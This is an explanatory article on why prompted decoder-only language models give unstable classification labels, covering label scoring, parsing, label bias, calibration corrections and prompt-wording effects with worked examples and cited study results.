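# Why decoder-only language models give unreliable classification labels, and how prompt wording misleads them

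## How encoder and decoder models assign a label

Text classification means assigning labels from a predefined list to pieces of text. A spam filter, for example, labels each email as spam or not spam. For several years the usual tool was an encoder, a language model that reads the whole text in both directions and that developers train on labeled examples. Since ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, many people have instead described the task to a chat model in ordinary words, pasted in the text and taken the label from the reply. Most chat models are decoder-only models, which read from left to right and predict the next token (a word or part of one).

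Prompting a chat model needs no training data and takes minutes to set up. However, the label can change when the user rewords the request, reorders the options or extracts the answer by another method, even though the text being classified stays the same. Encoders remain in wide use. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) reports that one encoder, BERT-base, had 90 million downloads in March 2025.

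A shop wants to label a product review as positive, negative or mixed. The review reads, "The battery lasts two days, but the screen scratched within a week."

### The review in a trained encoder

BERT, which Google released in 2018, is the standard example of an encoder. Its tokenizer splits the review into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 and puts a special classification token in front. In the smaller version of the model, each token enters the network as a vector, a list of 768 numbers, and the vectors pass through 12 layers. In each layer, a mechanism called self-attention updates every token's vector with information from the other tokens. This attention runs in both directions (*BERT*, 2018), so the vector for "battery" can take in information from "scratched", which comes later in the sentence.

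After the last layer, the vector at the classification token, called the pooled vector, represents the whole review. Some encoders instead average the vectors of all the tokens, which *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) also covers.

A classification layer turns the pooled vector into a label. It is a table of weights with one row per class. Multiplying each row by the pooled vector gives one score per class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

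$$p(c \mid h) = \frac{e^{w_c \cdot h}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{w_k \cdot h}}$$

Here $h$ is the pooled vector, $w_c$ is the row of weights for class $c$, and $K$ is the number of classes. Suppose the review scores 0.4 for positive, 2.1 for negative and 1.6 for mixed. The exponentials are 1.49, 8.17 and 4.95, which sum to 14.61. Dividing each by this sum gives probabilities of 0.10, 0.56 and 0.34, so the encoder returns "negative".

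Training on labelled reviews sets the weights. *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* (2019) describes the usual procedure, which adjusts the new classification layer and all of BERT's existing weights together to raise the probability of the correct label. For three classes, the new layer has 2,304 weights, while BERT has about 110 million. The shop could call its classes 0, 1 and 2 instead of using words like "negative", and the encoder would learn the same boundaries from the same examples.

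Once trained, an encoder of this kind can return only the three labels, and it gives the same review the same probabilities each time, apart from small numerical noise. However, its results can vary between training runs. BERT's developers found that fine-tuning the larger version on small datasets sometimes went wrong, so they restarted it several times and kept the best result. For a similar reason, Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026) trained each encoder in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* from three random starting points.

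### The review in a prompted decoder

A chat model receives the same review inside a prompt, after an instruction such as "Classify this customer review as positive, negative or mixed. Answer with one word." The instruction, the options and the review form one string, and the network processes all of it with the same computation.

Attention here runs in one direction only, so each token's vector draws on the tokens before it and never on those after it. (The order of the material in the prompt can therefore matter.) Only the vector at the last position draws on the entire prompt, and from this vector the model predicts what comes next:

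$$p(v \mid x) = \frac{e^{u_v \cdot h}}{\sum_{j=1}^{V} e^{u_j \cdot h}}$$

In this formula $x$ is the prompt, $h$ is the vector at its last position, $u_v$ is the row of weights for token $v$, and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. The decoder uses the same softmax function as the encoder, but it divides the probability among every token it could write, including punctuation, fragments of computer code and words in other languages, rather than among three classes. *Advancing Single and Multi-Task Text Classification Through Large Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens for the Llama models tested.

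For the review, the probabilities might be 0.41 for "Negative", 0.33 for "Mixed", 0.09 for "The" and 0.04 for "Positive", with the remaining 0.13 spread thinly over all other tokens. These numbers are invented, like the scores above. If the software always takes the most probable token, the answer is "Negative". If it draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, "Mixed" appears in about a third of the runs. "The" appears in about one run in eleven and begins a longer reply, such as "The review is mixed".

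The model writes a longer reply one token at a time, adding each new token to the string before it predicts the next. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, gives the standard rule for the probability of a whole answer, which multiplies together the probabilities of its parts:

$$P(a_1 a_2 \dots a_n) = p(a_1 \mid x) \cdot p(a_2 \mid x, a_1) \cdots p(a_n \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{n-1})$$

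Here $a_1$ to $a_n$ are the tokens of the answer in order, so each factor depends on the prompt and the tokens already written. Roitman objects that a yes-or-no decision has only two possible outcomes, but the model has to choose among all possible strings. Someone must also convert the string back into a label. The model may also favour some label words whatever the review contains, which is known as label bias.

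The formulas also show how prompt wording can change the label. The trained encoder computes $h$ from the review alone, but the prompted decoder computes it from every token of the prompt. Replacing "Classify this customer review" with "What does this customer think?" therefore changes $h$ and all 128,000 scores. Most such changes are too small to affect the label, but when "Negative" is at 0.41 and "Mixed" is at 0.33, a modest shift is enough to reverse their order.

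### Instruction tuning, zero-shot and few-shot use

After its first training, a decoder only continues text, so it might follow the shop's prompt with a second review. Developers correct this with instruction tuning, in which they train the model further on many written requests, each with a suitable response, until it tends to do what a request asks. *BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026) names FLAN and InstructGPT as early examples. In classification, instruction tuning shifts more of the probability onto the label words.

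An instruction-tuned model can do zero-shot classification, which means assigning labels from a written description of the task without seeing any labelled examples from it. Aarab uses the term strictly, ruling out labelled examples both in training and in choosing the model, but warns that undocumented pretraining data may still include public test sets. In few-shot classification, the prompt also contains a few labelled examples. These examples don't change the model's weights and serve only as additional text before the review.

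Examples usually help, but not always. Zhao and colleagues tested prompts with and without examples on MASSIVE, a set of requests to a voice assistant with 60 possible intents. Five examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 62.7% to 82.0%, but GPT-4's only from 81.9% to 83.3%. On 20 Newsgroups, a set of news posts sorted into 20 topics, five examples lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 80.4% to zero. Random guessing would score about 5%, so the zero suggests answers in an unusable form, which a classification layer cannot produce, rather than an inability to tell the topics apart.

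### Intermediate cases

Encoder and decoder models can both assign a label through either a trained classifier or a prompt, so the architecture does not determine the method.

Encoders can classify text from a description of each label. The method in *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification* (2019) turns each label into a sentence, called a hypothesis, and tests whether the text entails it, meaning that it follows from the text. For the review, the hypotheses could be "This review is positive", "This review is negative" and "This review is mixed". An encoder trained on general sentence pairs, with no product reviews among them, scores each hypothesis against the review, and the review gets the label whose hypothesis scores highest. The shop can add a fourth label by writing another hypothesis.

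This freedom makes the labels depend on wording. Piccolo and colleagues cite work on emotion labels by Plaza-del Arco and others, where the choice of hypothesis changed the results considerably and no single wording was best across datasets. A second method uses the encoders' original training task, which is filling in hidden words. The user writes "This review is" followed by a blank, then compares the probabilities of the label words for the blank. *It's All in The [MASK]* (2025) applies instruction tuning to such encoders. It also notes that earlier versions of the approach needed a custom prompt for each task and often did worse than a classification layer.

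Decoders can also assign a label without generating text. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) compares two ways of training them on labelled data. One adds a classification layer that takes the final token's vector as input. This vector serves as the pooled vector because only the final token can attend to the whole text. The other keeps the prompt and trains the model to write the correct label after it.

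| | Classification layer, trained on labelled examples | Labels given in words at the time of use |
|---|---|---|
| **Encoder** | BERT with a softmax over fixed classes | Entailment test, or label words in a blank |
| **Decoder-only model** | Classification layer on the final token | Prompted chat model |

Decision models, which have been on sale or open release since September 2026, belong in the right-hand column. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) formally defines a decision model as a system that takes in a state (here the review), a question and a set of options, and returns a probability for each option from a single pass through the network, without writing any text. The name describes only the interface. Piccolo and colleagues point out that a closed system of this type may just extract the probabilities that an ordinary language model gives to the labels. Somebody still has to word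 the question and the options, although providers claim that rewording them makes little difference.

### Accuracy and stability

Suppose the shop tries two prompts on 100 reviews that its staff have already labelled, and each prompt gets 85 right. The prompts look interchangeable. Yet if the 15 errors of one fall on different reviews from the 15 errors of the other, the two disagree on 30 reviews. If both make the same errors, they disagree on none, and if the errors fall independently, they disagree on roughly a quarter. In general, for two prompts with accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ that add up to at least 1, the share of disagreement $D$ can lie anywhere in this range:

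$$|a_1 - a_2| \le D \le 2 - a_1 - a_2$$

Two prompts can therefore be equally accurate and still label many reviews differently. This may not matter for the shop's monthly average, but it does matter if staff telephone every customer whose review is labelled negative, because the choice of prompt then determines who gets a call.

Agreement is the share of items that receive the same label twice. Repeat agreement compares two runs of the same prompt, and rewording agreement compares two prompts with the same meaning. Repeat agreement is the baseline for rewording agreement. If 4 reviews in 100 change label when the prompt stays the same, a similar number of changes after a rewording is not evidence that the wording had an effect. High agreement doesn't show that the labels are accurate, since a model that labels every item "positive" has perfect agreement.

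Raw agreement also looks high when one label is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that would arise by chance if each prompt kept its overall share of each label but handed the labels out at random:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. For the two prompts that agree on 70 reviews in 100, kappa depends on how their labels are distributed. If each prompt's labels are spread evenly over the three classes, chance agreement is 0.33 and kappa is 0.55. If 80% of each prompt's labels are positive and the rest are split evenly, chance agreement is 0.66 and kappa is only 0.12.

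Uneven class sizes also distort accuracy. If 90 reviews in 100 are positive and 10 are negative, a model that always answers "positive" is 90% accurate. Many studies therefore report macro-F1. For each class, precision is the share of items given the label that belong to the class, and recall is the share of items in the class that are given the label. F1 is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$, and macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The model that always answers "positive" has an F1 of 0.95 on positive reviews and 0 on negative ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.47. Studies usually report differences in macro-F1 in points, where one point is 0.01.

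Like accuracy, macro-F1 compares labels with the correct answers, not with the labels produced by other prompts. Piccolo and colleagues found that the scores of their best systems without task-specific training, including one general-purpose language model, had a standard deviation of about one point across prompts. This is reassuring about quality, but a fair number of individual texts can change label while the score stays steady.

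### Architecture, prompt, or size and training

Several things could cause a label to change. Roitman blames the architecture, and argues that using a sequential text generator for a single judgement makes the label sensitive to phrasing and to the order of options, which better prompting will not fix. This is hard to confirm because most comparisons change several things at once. A typical study compares a small encoder that has a classification layer and thousands of labelled examples with a large decoder that has a prompt and no labelled examples.

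Weller and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of architecture. They trained pairs of encoders and decoders, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, on the same data with the same recipe. The models in each pair differ only in the direction of attention and the training objective (the encoder fills in hidden words, and the decoder predicts the next one). On MNLI, a standard test of entailment, the encoder with 150 million parameters scored 89.2 and the decoder with 400 million scored 88.2. At these sizes, then, architecture and objective together affect accuracy enough to outweigh the decoder's larger size. These scores don't show how either model would respond to a reworded request.

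Training can have a far larger effect. Zhao and colleagues gave Llama3-8B, a decoder with 8 billion parameters, the same kind of prompt for the 20 Newsgroups task before and after training it on labelled posts. Its accuracy rose from 52.2% to 91.6% with no change in architecture, passing the 88.1% of RoBERTa-large, a trained encoder. Zhao and colleagues think the decoder likely did better than the encoder because it is many times larger.

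An unstable label may therefore come from the prompt, the model's size and training, or its architecture. If the prompt is responsible, encoders that classify from a written hypothesis should also be sensitive to wording, and the emotion studies suggest that they are. If size and training are responsible, the same rewording should change a weak decoder's labels more than a strong one's. Piccolo and colleagues found clear instability in Qwen3.5-2B, a general model with 2 billion parameters, and little in the much stronger GPT-6 Luna. Any instability that remains in strong, well-trained decoders under a complete and neutral prompt can be attributed to the architecture.

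## How a label is read from next-token probabilities, and what biases this adds

A decoder-only model returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary, but the shop wants one of three labels. There are two common ways to get a label from these probabilities. Label scoring compares the probability of each label word directly after the prompt and returns the class whose word is most probable. Parsing lets the model write a reply and then searches the reply for a label. The two methods can give different labels for the same review, prompt and model, and each adds errors that have little to do with the review.

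### Label scoring and parsing

Label scoring takes one pass through the network and involves no random sampling. For the battery review, it compares the probabilities of "Negative" (0.41), "Mixed" (0.33) and "Positive" (0.04), and ignores the remaining 0.22. It always returns a label, even if the three words together have only a ten-thousandth of the probability.

Researchers have to decide which strings count as a label, because many vocabularies have separate tokens for "Negative", "negative" and the same word after a space. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) added together the probabilities of each answer with and without a leading space, and excluded from the main comparisons any condition in which the two possible answers together had less than 30% of the probability.

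Labels that take several tokens cause a further difficulty, because the probability of a string is a product and shrinks with every token. Suppose the shop names one class "neither good nor bad", and each of its four words is one token with probability 0.6. The whole label gets 0.6⁴, or 0.13, and loses to a one-token label at 0.2. The usual remedy is to average the logarithms over the $\ell$ tokens of the label $y$:

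$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{j=1}^{\ell} \log p(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

The long label now scores higher, at 0.6 per token against 0.2. But averaging favours labels with predictable endings. After "neither good", the words "nor bad" are almost certain whatever the review contains, so they raise the label's average.

Parsing avoids these choices but depends on a search rule. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) tested several Llama models. They converted each reply to lower case and searched for every label as a separate word. A reply that contained two labels counted as a failure, so "Negative, not positive" would fail even though its meaning is clear. For multiple-choice questions they searched for the capital letters A to D, so a reply that began with the article "A" could be counted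 as choosing the first option. A prompt that makes the model's replies wordier can therefore lower the measured accuracy even if the model's judgements stay the same.

### Surface form competition

Label scoring also penalises a class when the model has other ways of expressing it. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) calls the effect by that name because different wordings compete for a fixed amount of probability. One of the paper's example questions is what a person should use to submerge themselves in water, and the only sensible option is "Whirlpool bath". A language model puts much of its probability on "Bathtub", a good answer that isn't among the options. This leaves less for "Whirlpool bath", so a poor option made of common words can score higher.

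They also describe an example with GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. When asked to choose between "USA" and "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gives "USA" the higher probability. When "USA" is replaced with "U.S. of A.", a rarer string for the same country, it gives "Canada" the higher probability. Similarly, if a shop names a class "unfavourable" instead of "negative", the model may assign fewer reviews to it.

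Their correction divides the probability of each option by the probability it would have without the question:

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

$x_{\text{domain}}$ is a short string that only sets up the kind of answer. For the sentence "The bar closed because", it is the word "because". An option such as "it was 3 AM" scores well if the full sentence makes it much more likely than "because" alone does, however rare the option is.

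On SST-2, a set of film reviews with two classes, this correction raised the accuracy of the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 54.5% to 80.0% without any examples in the prompt. But on HellaSwag, where the model picks the continuation of a passage, it lowered the largest GPT-3's accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5%, while plain averaging over tokens reached 77.2%.

Holtzman and colleagues also scored answers with the denominator alone, so the model chose without seeing the question. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, this meant giving the same answer every time. The GPT-3 version with 2.7 billion parameters scored 62.2% this way, compared with 58.5% when the labels were scored with the passage and question in place.

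### Label bias and its correction

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) gave the first detailed account of label bias in few-shot prompts. They prompted the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 with four labelled film reviews and changed only the order of the examples. Accuracy ranged from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. They traced this variation to three biases.

GPT-3 favoured labels that were frequent in the prompt or appeared near its end. Position could outweigh frequency. When three positive examples were followed by a negative one, nearly 90% of the predicted labels were negative. GPT-3 also favoured words that are common in ordinary text. On DBPedia, which has 14 equally large topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist", and the frequency of a label name on the web correlated at 0.67 with how often the model chose it.

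Together these preferences mostly shift the probabilities of all texts in one direction. For one film-review prompt, the model gave almost every review a probability above 0.5 of being positive, so the usual cut-off of 0.5 produced many false positives. Raising the cut-off to 0.68 gave 94% accuracy with the same probabilities, so the model could tell positive reviews from negative ones, and the errors came from the cut-off.

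Their correction estimates the shift by replacing the text with something empty, such as "N/A", and recording the label probabilities. They called this contextual calibration. (In much of the literature, calibration means agreement between stated confidence and accuracy, which is a different property.) If $x$ is the prompt with the review and $x_0$ is the same prompt with the empty input, the corrected probability of class $c$ is:

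$$q(c \mid x) = \frac{p(c \mid x)\,/\,p(c \mid x_0)}{\sum_{k} p(k \mid x)\,/\,p(k \mid x_0)}$$

Suppose the model gives 0.7 for positive and 0.3 for negative on an empty input, and 0.6 and 0.4 on a real review. Without correction, the label is positive. Dividing each review probability by the matching empty-input probability gives 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 for positive and 0.4/0.3 = 1.33 for negative. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 0.39 and 0.61, so the label changes to negative. This happens because the review made "positive" less likely than it was with no review.

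With two classes, the division is the same as moving the cut-off for positive from 0.5 to 0.7. It can change which reviews are labelled positive, but not how the reviews are ranked by their probability of being positive.

The gains on GPT-3 were large. On AG News, a set of news items in four topics, the largest version's accuracy without examples rose from 43.9% to 73.9%. The gain depended on the choice of empty input. For the film reviews with one example in the prompt, accuracy was 66.5% uncorrected, 69.1% with "the" as the empty input, 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.4% with "the man." GPT-3 had no instruction tuning, so these figures come from a kind of model that few people would now use as a classifier.

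### When calibration hurts

An empty input cannot reveal a bias that comes from the subject matter, which Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) call domain-label bias. In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, they fed random words to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and asked it to choose between "neutral" and "hate". Random English words produced no preference. Random words from a dataset of tweets produced a probability of 0.95 for "hate" and 0.05 for "neutral", although the dataset contains nearly equal numbers of both. Words common in a shop's reviews, such as "refund" and "scratched", could similarly bias a model towards "negative".

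Domain-context calibration uses scrambled words from the task's own texts as the empty input. It draws as many random words as an average text contains, repeats this 20 times, and averages the resulting label probabilities. It then divides the label probabilities for each real text by these averages. Across three tweet datasets with strong domain-label bias, GPT-J had a macro-F1 of 56.0 with no examples in the prompt. Correction with "N/A" as the empty input lowered this to 30.9, while correction with scrambled tweets raised it to 65.9. One reason "N/A" did harm is that the model associates it with some labels more than others. On film and product reviews, dividing by the label probabilities for "N/A" biased GPT-J towards "positive".

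Renaming the classes "X" and "Y" also removed the domain-label bias, but the same associations that cause this bias help the model apply the labels. The meaningful names "neutral" and "hate" gave the best results after correction with scrambled words.

Label bias also occurs in encoders. Fei and colleagues tested RoBERTa-large, an encoder that fills in a blank, on 24 datasets without training it on them. Its preferences among label words were skewed too, and the same correction improved its performance by 26%. This suggests that label bias comes from using label words in a prompt rather than from the decoder architecture.

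Scrambled words can mislead as well when the task involves two texts. In QNLI, the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, noticed that a prompt with "N/A" as both question and answer leans strongly towards yes, presumably because the two strings match. Dividing by this answer then penalises "yes" for every real pair. Their alternative uses no artificial input. It averages the label probabilities over a batch of $M$ real, unlabelled texts and divides by that average:

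$$\hat{p}(c) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p(c \mid x_i), \qquad \hat{y}_i = \arg\max_c \frac{p(c \mid x_i)}{\hat{p}(c)}$$

About ten texts were enough for a usable estimate. Zhou and colleagues compared the methods on 13 tasks with PaLM 2-S, a Google model, using one example per class in the prompt:

| Correction | Text used to estimate the bias | Extra model calls | Mean accuracy, 13 tasks | Accuracy on QNLI |
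|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 | 66.2% | 81.2% |
| Contextual | "N/A" | 1 | 62.4% | 56.9% |
| Domain-context | Random words from the dataset | 20 | 65.0% | 65.6% |
| Batch | The texts to be classified | 0 | 74.4% | 82.5% |

On this model, the two older corrections did worse on average than no correction. Most of the 13 tasks involve pairs of texts, which earlier studies had largely avoided. Batch calibration can also reduce accuracy. With the larger PaLM 2-L, it lowered accuracy on QQP, a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, from 82.6% to 79.6%.

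Uneven classes can mislead the batch method, because the batch average then reflects the true mix of classes as well as the model's bias. Suppose 90 of the shop's 100 reviews are positive, and a model without label bias gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on average. The batch average is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 for positive and 0.18 for negative. If the model gives a positive review 0.8 for positive and 0.2 for negative, dividing by these averages gives 0.98 for positive and 1.11 for negative, so the method changes the correct label to negative.

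A partial safeguard is to tune the strength of the correction, from none to full or beyond. This raised the average for PaLM 2-S from 74.3% to 75.3%, but the tuning requires labelled data, which the shop hoped to do without.

Instruction tuning changes the picture again. Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, tested ten models with 7 to 40 billion parameters, half of them instruction-tuned, on 279 tasks. They objected that earlier work judged corrections by accuracy and never measured the bias itself, so they used two direct measures:

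$$\text{BiasScore} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{c}\left|\bar{p}(c) - \frac{1}{K}\right|, \qquad \text{RSD} = \frac{1}{a}\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c}(a_c - a)^2}$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes, $\bar{p}(c)$ is the average probability of label $c$ when every true class counts equally, $a_c$ is the accuracy on texts of class $c$, and $a$ is the overall accuracy. The BiasScore measures how far the average label probabilities are from equal, and the relative standard deviation (RSD) measures how unevenly errors are spread across classes. A model that gives "positive" 0.52 and "negative" 0.48 for every review has a BiasScore of only 0.02. But it gets all positive reviews right and all negative ones wrong, so with equal classes its RSD is 1.

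With zero or two examples in the prompt, every model had an RSD of at least 0.6, and the models without instruction tuning were around 0.9. Eight examples lowered the RSD to about 0.4, and more helped little. Instruction tuning reduced the RSD but often raised the BiasScore, so the tuned models spread their errors more evenly but favored some labels more strongly.

Correcting with "N/A" made label bias substantially worse in the instruction-tuned models. Correcting with scrambled words helped when the prompt contained few examples but mostly failed with eight or more. Training on 16 labelled examples improved accuracy far more than either correction, although some unevenness remained. Reif and Schwartz did better by estimating the bias from the model's predictions on the labelled examples already in the prompt, but this also requires having such examples. Calibration therefore suits models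 without instruction tuning, short prompts and single texts, and may do little for an instruction-tuned model whose prompt is full of examples.

### Underspecified prompts

Many of the prompts in this research did not state the task. Fei and colleagues, for example, gave no task description in their main experiments, to minimize human engineering. Pecher and colleagues tested how much of the reported instability comes from such underspecified prompts, which leave out the task, the allowed labels or what the labels mean.

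They wrote ten minimal prompts and ten instruction prompts for each of three datasets: SST-2 (film reviews), AG News (news topics) and MMLU (four-option exam questions). A minimal prompt for a film review gives the review and then an unfinished sentence, such as "Overall, my feedback to the film is". An instruction prompt asks for the sentiment and lists "negative" and "positive" as the only options. They ran both formats on Llama-2 13B, Llama-3.1 8B and Llama-3.2 3B, each with and without instruction tuning, and read the answers by label scoring and by parsing. The table gives some of the mean accuracies over ten prompts, with standard deviations in brackets.

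| Model | Task | Reading method | Minimal prompts | Instruction prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, instruction-tuned | MMLU | Label scoring | 51.2% (20.7) | 68.9% (0.7) |
| Llama-3.1, instruction-tuned | Film reviews | Parsing | 14.2% (15.4) | 91.3% (1.3) |
| Llama-3.1, instruction-tuned | News topics | Parsing | 8.6% (14.2) | 68.0% (5.2) |
| Llama-3.2, not instruction-tuned | Film reviews | Label scoring | 82.6% (5.1) | 77.6% (11.9) |
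| Llama-2, not instruction-tuned | Film reviews | Parsing | 3.2% (3.4) | 0.2% (0.3) |

In the first row, scores ranged from decent to no better than guessing across the ten minimal prompts, but hardly varied across the ten instruction prompts. Minimal prompts had low parsing scores because a model can express the correct sentiment without using a label word, for example by finishing "my feedback to the film is" with "a delightful surprise".

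With minimal prompts, the untuned Llama-3.1 gave each of the four news-topic label words a probability between 0.00005 and 0.00025, and its most probable tokens had nothing to do with the task. Pecher and colleagues doubt that decisions based on such tiny values are reliable. Instruction prompts raised the label words' probabilities to between 0.03 and 0.11. Prompts that gave the label words more probability tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.76 for Llama-3.1, 0.53 for Llama-3.2 and 0.34 for Llama-2.

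The ranking of the labels can be right even when their probabilities are low. After minimal prompts, the untuned Llama-3.2 gave "negative" and "positive" a probability of about 0.004 each, but it still labelled 82.6% of the film reviews correctly.

Fuller instructions did not always help, as the last two rows of the table show. The clearest exception was news topics, where minimal prompts with label scoring beat instruction prompts on all three Llama models without instruction tuning, by about 20 points on Llama-3.2. The instruction-tuned Llama-2 did better with instruction prompts, at 70.4% against 61.6%. The label words may partly explain the exceptions. Given instruction prompts, the untuned Llama-3.2 assigned an average probability of 0.089 to "world" and 0.011 to the awkward label "sci./tech.". Surface form competition would produce such a gap, but the experiment did not test for it.

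Adding labelled examples to the prompt was the most consistent remedy. With minimal prompts on film reviews, it raised the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1's label-scoring accuracy from 84.8% to 95.1% and cut the standard deviation from 4.0 to 0.4. Calibration was less consistent, and it lowered the untuned Llama-3.1's accuracy on news topics from 62.9% to 54.9% with instruction prompts. The special markers that chat models expect around each turn improved the written answers but made label scoring worse.

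To find out where the information gets lost, Pecher and colleagues trained a linear probe for each layer, a simple classifier that takes the layer's internal vectors as input. They trained the probes on labelled texts and tested them on new ones. In the middle layers, the probes did well with both prompt formats, almost as well as when the prompt contained examples. Accuracy peaked around layer 20 and fell to roughly the level of guessing in the last layers. Pecher and colleagues conclude that the models can solve the task internally and that underspecified prompts harm performance in the final layers, where the model prepares its output.

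The middle-layer result is evidence that the model keeps the information in the text despite a poor prompt. But the probes learned from labelled texts, which the prompted model never had, so they show only that training could recover the label. The drop in the probes' accuracy in the last layers also doesn't show that the information is lost there. Label scoring is itself a linear comparison of the vector after the last layer, and it reached 68.9% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, so the information must still be present.

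These models all date from 2023 and 2024 and are small by current standards, so the experiment is strong evidence about how to interpret older findings of instability but weaker evidence about current systems.

### When the first token and the written answer disagree

Even with a full prompt, label scoring can return a different label from the one the model would have written. Suppose a chat model starts nearly all its replies to the shop with "The", so that "The" has a probability of 0.95, "Negative" 0.02 and "Mixed" 0.01. Label scoring returns "negative" because it is the more likely of the two labels, but if the model writes a full reply, it may produce "The review is mixed". Label scoring compares only openings that the model rarely uses, and the more likely of these may not match the label in its usual reply.

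*My Answer is C* (2024) compared label scoring with parsing the written answer on multiple-choice questions, and found that the two often disagree for instruction-tuned models. The mismatch is worst on sensitive topics, where the model may decline to answer. Label scoring still assigns an ordinary label to a refusal, whereas parsing records a failure. First-token choices also changed more with the prompt format than written answers did, and favoured particular options more strongly. Option letters and positions also contribute to this bias.

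*Look at the Text* (2024) altered the questions in various ways and found the written answers more stable than the first-token answers. For Mistral, the one model whose first token and written answer agreed, the two were about equally stable. This suggests much of the extra instability comes from the mismatch between first token and written answer. A prompt that gets the model to begin with the label removes the most obvious source of mismatch, and the 30% threshold that Laubrock applied detects cases where the prompt has failed to do so.

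### When the answer ignores what the model represents

Laubrock's experiment concerns a deeper failure, in which the label words have enough probability but their order is wrong. Laubrock asked six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters whether German texts came from a human or an AI, and tested each model before and after post-training, which covers instruction tuning and later stages. The score for each text was the difference between the log probabilities of the two answers, averaged over both orders of the options.

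The measure of success is the sensitivity $d'$ from signal detection theory. It is zero if AI and human texts score equally for "AI" on average, and negative if human texts score higher. Unlike accuracy, it doesn't depend on where the cut-off lies.

Linear probes separated the texts well, with a median $d'$ of 1.35 for short chat messages and 3.70 for textbook summaries. The $d'$ of the models' answers was often near zero or negative. After post-training, Qwen3 8B had a $d'$ of −1.01 on newspaper articles, so the features of AI writing pushed its answer towards "human". On average, post-training lowered $d'$ by 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56).

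Calibration cannot fix an answer of this kind. Dividing by a constant shifts every text's score equally, so it moves the cut-off but does not correct an inverted ranking. Labelled examples can do more. Adding 16 of them reliably raised $d'$ for the chat messages in 8 of 11 conditions.

To locate the change, Laubrock copied internal states between the versions of a model before and after its first stage of post-training. In the two models tested this way on textbook summaries, copying the states at the positions after the text transferred the change from the middle layers onward, while copying the states of the text itself did not. By that depth, the effect of post-training was in how the model used the text when processing the question.

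Post-training can also improve a model's answers. Several of the original models answered poorly when judging whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true, and post-training corrected them. The probes were nearly perfect throughout. In another test, adding about 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of news texts to 20,000 ordinary training conversations improved the answers on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but inverted them on chat messages. Evidently, a small amount of training data can determine which way a model answers.

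The probe results warrant the same caution as those in the Llama experiment, because a classifier based only on word counts reached a $d'$ of 1.73 on the chat messages, higher than the typical probe. The models may represent little more here than vocabulary and style, which an encoder trained on labelled texts could also learn to use.

### How much of the instability comes from the scoring method

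Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that most reported prompt sensitivity comes from the scoring rather than from the models themselves. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates that differed in wording, option format and how they asked for the answer. Four models were open, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and three were commercial (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Every model always wrote its most probable token, so random sampling did not affect the results.

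They then scored the answers in two ways. The conventional method used label scoring for the three multiple-choice benchmarks and fixed matching rules for the open questions. In the alternative method, Gemini 2.0 Flash received the question, the correct answer and the model's written reply, and classified the reply as correct or incorrect.

With label scoring, the accuracy of Gemma-2, one of the open models, on the science questions of ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, its mean accuracy was 90%, with a standard deviation of half a point. (A reported range of 17 points under the judge must be a mistake, since 12 values with that range have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points.) Replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge gave almost the same result.

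The ranking of the models also became more consistent across templates. For the four open models on ARC-Challenge, Hua and colleagues found that the average rank correlation between pairs of templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means that the models always come in the same order.

A good enough fixed rule can produce rankings as stable as the judge's. For the mathematics benchmark, the rule simplified each expression and checked whether it equalled the correct one, and stability was 0.96 with both methods. The instability therefore comes from crude scoring, which a careful parser can avoid. This fits the findings on first-token mismatch, and older reports of large swings under label scoring are thus weak evidence about the written answers of instruction-tuned models.

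The objection explains only part of the variation. The Llama experiment used label scoring throughout, yet better prompts cut the standard deviation on MMLU from 20.7 to 0.7 points. A complete prompt can therefore make a crude scoring method adequate. The judge also left some rankings unstable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the correlation for the same four open models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50.

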